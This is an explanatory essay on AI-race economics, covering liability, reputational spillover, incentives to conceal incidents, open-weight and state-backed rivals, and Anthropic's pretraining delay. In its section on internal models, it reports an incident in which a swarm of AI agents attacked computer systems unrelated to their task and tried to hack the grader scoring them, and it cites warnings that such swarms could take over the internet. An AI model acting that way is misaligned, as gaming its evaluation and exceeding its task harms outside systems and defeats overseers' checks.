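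### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to make them appear undressed. Most of the victims had never used Grok.

Regulators acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, and the European Commission opened one under a law that caps them at 6 percent. X restricted the image tool to paying subscribers, then blocked such edits of real people.

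Investors seem to have minded less. On 6 January, while the scandal was in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. In November, Kharazian called xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data.

The effect on advertisers is unknown because X was a private company in January and did not publish monthly advertising or subscription sales. Apple, Disney and IBM paused their advertising on X in 2023 after Elon Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, but the advertisers still there in 2026 were probably less easily put off by controversy.

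### When one firm's disaster hurts the others

Trout argues that business customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the safety of one firm's product. A careless firm can therefore benefit from its rivals' good reputation, and a careful firm can suffer from a disaster it did not cause. After the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that US sales of other German cars also fell relative to sales of cars from other countries.

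Suppose five AI developers would each lose $20 billion of business if any of them caused a disaster. One of them could spend $2 billion to cut its chance of causing a disaster by 5 percentage points. That would save the industry an expected $5 billion but the firm only $1 billion, so the firm doesn't spend the money.

A shared loss also weakens deterrence in the $100 billion race. If the loser suffers as much as a careless winner, the upper threshold rises from $40 billion to $66.7 billion, because a firm that stays careful still pays for its rival's accident. Only the part of a reputational cost that moves customers from the careless firm to the careful one widens the gap between their payoffs.

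The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned the public against every American nuclear operator. The companies then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Their mutual insurer requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though it depends on a federal regulator that can revoke licences.

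Congress made nuclear plant operators share each other's accident costs in 1975, but they didn't set up a joint safety body until after the accident. Friedman's plan to make AI developers share liability might not prompt them to set one up before an accident either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed a safety standards body, according to Rike and Buchanan, but its members would be competing far harder than power companies do.

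### Whether a safe reputation wins customers

Some people in the industry argue that safety pays for itself because businesses prefer a developer they regard as careful. Anthropic's lead in the Ramp figures fits this view. The best evidence may be consumers' reaction in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped 295 percent in a day, while downloads of Claude rose 51 percent. This is a better comparison than most because the event was sudden and the two firms were close rivals. But the figures reflect only a few days of anger over a political dispute, and consumers supply a minority of Anthropic's revenue.

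Business customers look less loyal. Kitson notes that companies regularly switch when a better model comes out. In an August survey, 53 of 162 enterprises named OpenAI as their main platform for building AI agents and 18 named Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that the military dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

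Trout's distinction between frequent and rare failures may reconcile these findings. A developer whose models make fewer things up will win customers, because customers notice such errors every week. They see no such difference when a developer works to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Whether penalties teach firms to hide incidents

A firm that discovers a break-in nobody else has noticed can compare two costs. Disclosure costs it L. Concealment costs it L plus a penalty F, but only if someone finds out, which has probability p. It will disclose only if

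F > L × (1 − p) / p

If disclosing an incident costs a company $5 billion and a hidden incident has a 25 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $15 billion, on top of the $5 billion, to make hiding the incident more expensive on average. Each extra dollar of punishment for a disclosed incident raises the required concealment penalty by three dollars.

The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the disclosed cases and 3.6 percent in the withheld ones. The researchers conclude that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. If AI developers do the same, the mild commercial aftermath of the 2026 disclosures is a poor guide to what a serious failure would cost.

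American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless there was an accident or a crime. A regulator could give AI developers similar protection for reporting near misses, while leaving victims free to sue. The regulator could not stop customers from reacting to these reports, but if every developer had to report, each report would stand out less.

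## Rivals and uses that escape the costs

An American company that sells AI to American businesses is exposed to damages, insurance premiums and lost customers. A developer abroad may avoid most of these, and so may one that publishes its model for anyone to download.

### One liable firm and one exempt firm

Suppose only one firm in the $100 billion race faces an expected cost for cutting safety. The exempt rival will cut safety whatever the liable firm does, as both firms did when the cost was zero. The liable firm has to plan for a rival that cuts safety, so only the upper threshold of $40 billion matters to it.

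| Expected cost to the liable firm | Its choice | Its payoff | Exempt rival's payoff | Chance that a careless firm wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Cuts safety | $50bn | $50bn | 100% |
| $35bn | Cuts safety | $32.5bn | $50bn | 100% |
| $45bn | Keeps safety | $30bn | $70bn | 70% |

At a liability cost of $35 billion, the liable firm would earn only $30 billion by keeping safety, so it still cuts safety. If both firms faced that cost and trusted each other, both would keep safety. With one firm exempt, the cost only makes the liable firm poorer. At $45 billion, the liable firm does keep safety, but the exempt rival wins 70 percent of the time.

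The public still gains a little at $45 billion. In the earlier accident example, a careless winner has a 6 percent chance of causing an accident and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. With those risks, the chance of an accident is 6 percent if both firms cut safety, 4.5 percent if only the exempt firm does, and 1 percent if neither does.

Once the exempt firm knows that its rival will keep safety, a cost of $28.6 billion, the lower threshold, is enough to make it keep safety too. A government that can impose a cost of more than $40 billion on its own developers therefore needs only a smaller penalty for foreign ones.

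### Developers abroad

Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments, to help victims collect from foreign developers with no local assets. As of 2025, the United States had no such treaty in force with any country.

A law can instead make local companies liable for the foreign product. Under the new European directive, a person injured by a product from outside the EU can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and in some cases from a distributor. American product liability law traditionally applies to every business that sold the product. Many states now protect sellers that did nothing wrong, but often only if the victim can sue the manufacturer.

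These rules work better for physical goods than for chatbots, because someone in Lyon can use a Chinese company's website without anybody importing anything. They are more effective when a local business builds the foreign model into its own product, because that business can refuse an unsafe model or demand an indemnity. However, a small local seller may have too little money to pay damages.

Governments can also close their markets to developers that skip required precautions. If the liable firm is sure to take the precautions, closing markets worth 28.6 percent of the prize is enough to make a foreign rival take them too. Closing 20 percent is not enough, because the rival still expects $56 billion from skipping them, compared with $50 billion from taking them. But if the excluded buyers turn to the liable firm, its expected payoff rises from $30 billion to $44 billion, so it loses much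 less by being careful. Losing market access is a weak threat to a developer that earns most of its money at home.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies or stop people from training away the safeguards. Even an enforceable court judgment for victims would affect only the developer's next release.

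The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are not far behind the closed frontier, meaning the best models whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed frontier's earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a similar lag in September, with open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

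If every closed developer stopped improving its models for three months, customers could download an open model about as good as the best closed one. If only one firm stopped, another closed developer would probably overtake it first. Customers also have less reason to wait for closed developers than they did a year ago. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue.

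The 93 days may overstate the danger of slowing down, because followers get some of their speed from the leaders. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and a leader that stops improving gives them less to copy. Cheap open models also shrink the prize. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that these models will make AI a commodity and destroy the leading companies' profit margins. If that halved the prize in the two-firm race, the thresholds would halve too, to $14.3 billion and $20 billion.

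Courts can reach many of the companies that run open models for other people. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, an American company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Making such hosts liable for the models they offer would give them a reason to test the models first. It would not stop a criminal from running a copy on private hardware. Banning the release of dangerous weights would go further, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

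### Models that never leave the company

When a developer uses a model only internally, there are no buyers to refuse it, so the expected cost of lost sales mostly disappears. The expected legal cost also shrinks, because product liability generally applies only to products that someone has supplied. A victim would instead have to prove carelessness or persuade a court that developing the model was an abnormally dangerous activity.

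Models that a company uses only internally can still harm outsiders. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Ordinary legal damages for such a near miss would be small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

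This gap is especially important because developers use their newest models to build the next ones. According to ABC News, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. A firm could satisfy its customers by selling a carefully tested model while cutting safety work on the internal model that decides the race.

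Regulators can act where there are no buyers or plaintiffs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for government power to block the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control. By November he wanted that power to cover internal training and deployment too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland supports this but expects officials to face contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

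Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that applying the rule to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The rule makes a firm lose time, which in a short race deters it more than losing money would. Officials would need people inside the companies to enforce it, since outsiders could not tell whether a developer had waited.

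### Projects backed by a state

Liability is weakest against governments. Weil points out that the law shields many of them from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political incentives than economic ones. The remedies Weil proposes would mostly disappear if the United States nationalised its AI laboratories. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but it bars punitive damages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the Act does not allow strict liability for dangerous activities.

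A state can also make a private company harder to deter. Suppose a government values having a national champion in the lead at $100 billion and promises the company that sum for winning. The company's prize doubles to $200 billion, so the thresholds rise to $57.1 billion and $80 billion. If the government also promises to pay any damages, courts may not be able to deter the company at all.

Where liability, insurance and buyer demand don't reach a rival, agreements between governments would have to discourage it from cutting safety. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline helps each side learn about accidents, but it carries no penalty for cutting safety.

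### Pressure on rivals

Even if all of these gaps were closed, courts could not make a firm that speeds up a race pay damages for an accident that a hurried competitor later causes, as Weil's example of Meta and OpenAI showed.

In the two-firm race, when one firm cuts safety, the expected cost needed to keep its rival careful rises from the lower threshold to the upper one. If the expected cost is $35 billion, the rival then cuts safety too, and the first firm pays nothing for causing this.

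Safety research has the opposite problem, because it benefits rivals who can copy it for free. Weil therefore recommends prizes and public subsidies for it.

Amodei argues that a careful company also puts useful pressure on its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports from his own recruiting experience that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

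He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the method a bad tradeoff, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

### Whether one-sided costs help the least careful

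Critics of strict national rules say that they hand the lead to whoever takes the least care. In the race with one liable firm, liability still cut the chance of an accident from 6 to 4.5 percent when the exempt firm was as dangerous as a careless liable firm. Liability would increase the total risk only if the exempt firm's own risk were above 13.5 percent, which is more than twice the liable firm's risk when it cuts safety.

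That calculation counts only accidents. Amodei's concern about China is also about power, since he believes democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. People who share this concern may reject a one-sided rule even if it makes accidents less likely.

A rule does less harm if the exempt firms have little chance of winning. Suppose an exempt firm that is far behind has a 5 percent chance of beating a leader that cuts safety and a 10 percent chance of beating one that doesn't. The leader expects $90 billion if it doesn't cut safety, so an expected cost of about $5.3 billion is enough to deter it from cutting. In that case, the leading American developers compete mainly with each other, and American law can bind all of them.

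The argument therefore depends heavily on how far behind the exempt firms are. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and according to Mowshowitz, he considers this long enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wants to protect the lead by restricting chip exports to China.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. The time needed depends on how much safety is sought. A 12-month lead is long enough for a few months of testing, but far too short if researchers still have to discover how to control the system.

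Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions whether a small lead in AI models would bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If it wouldn't, such a lead is worth less than governments assume, and the careful side risks less by slowing down.

Precautions can also protect a lead. Better security makes a model's weights harder to steal, which denies rivals a shortcut.

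### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

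The company had made other costly choices. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which postponed some launches. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

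Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also 45 percent of Kimi's 93-day lag. But in Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Adopting the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

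If Lifland is right, the delay reduces Anthropic's lead only slightly, which supports the view that some precautions do little competitive harm. It also gives the rest of the world little extra time, though Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make its own model safer.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be better able to judge.

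A third commenter defended slowing down without stopping. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of coming first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent, and stopping would reduce it to 60. If slowing down lowered Anthropic's chance of coming first to 40 percent, it would still improve the overall odds as long as it raised the chance that Anthropic's AI goes well above 85 percent.

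Amodei wants rules that bind everyone because he thinks companies can take only some of these steps alone. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and in November he asked Congress for a law.

He does not think liability can replace that law. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, which is a negligence standard. He wants regulation as well.

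Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that the company asking for a slower pace is currently winning. A rule that delays every firm equally tends to preserve the leader's position. However, a firm with no lead could want the same rule. In the two-firm race, a firm expects $30 billion if only it keeps safety and $50 billion if its rival has to keep safety too. The calculation can't settle Karpf's other question, whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

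A national law would still leave out China. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.
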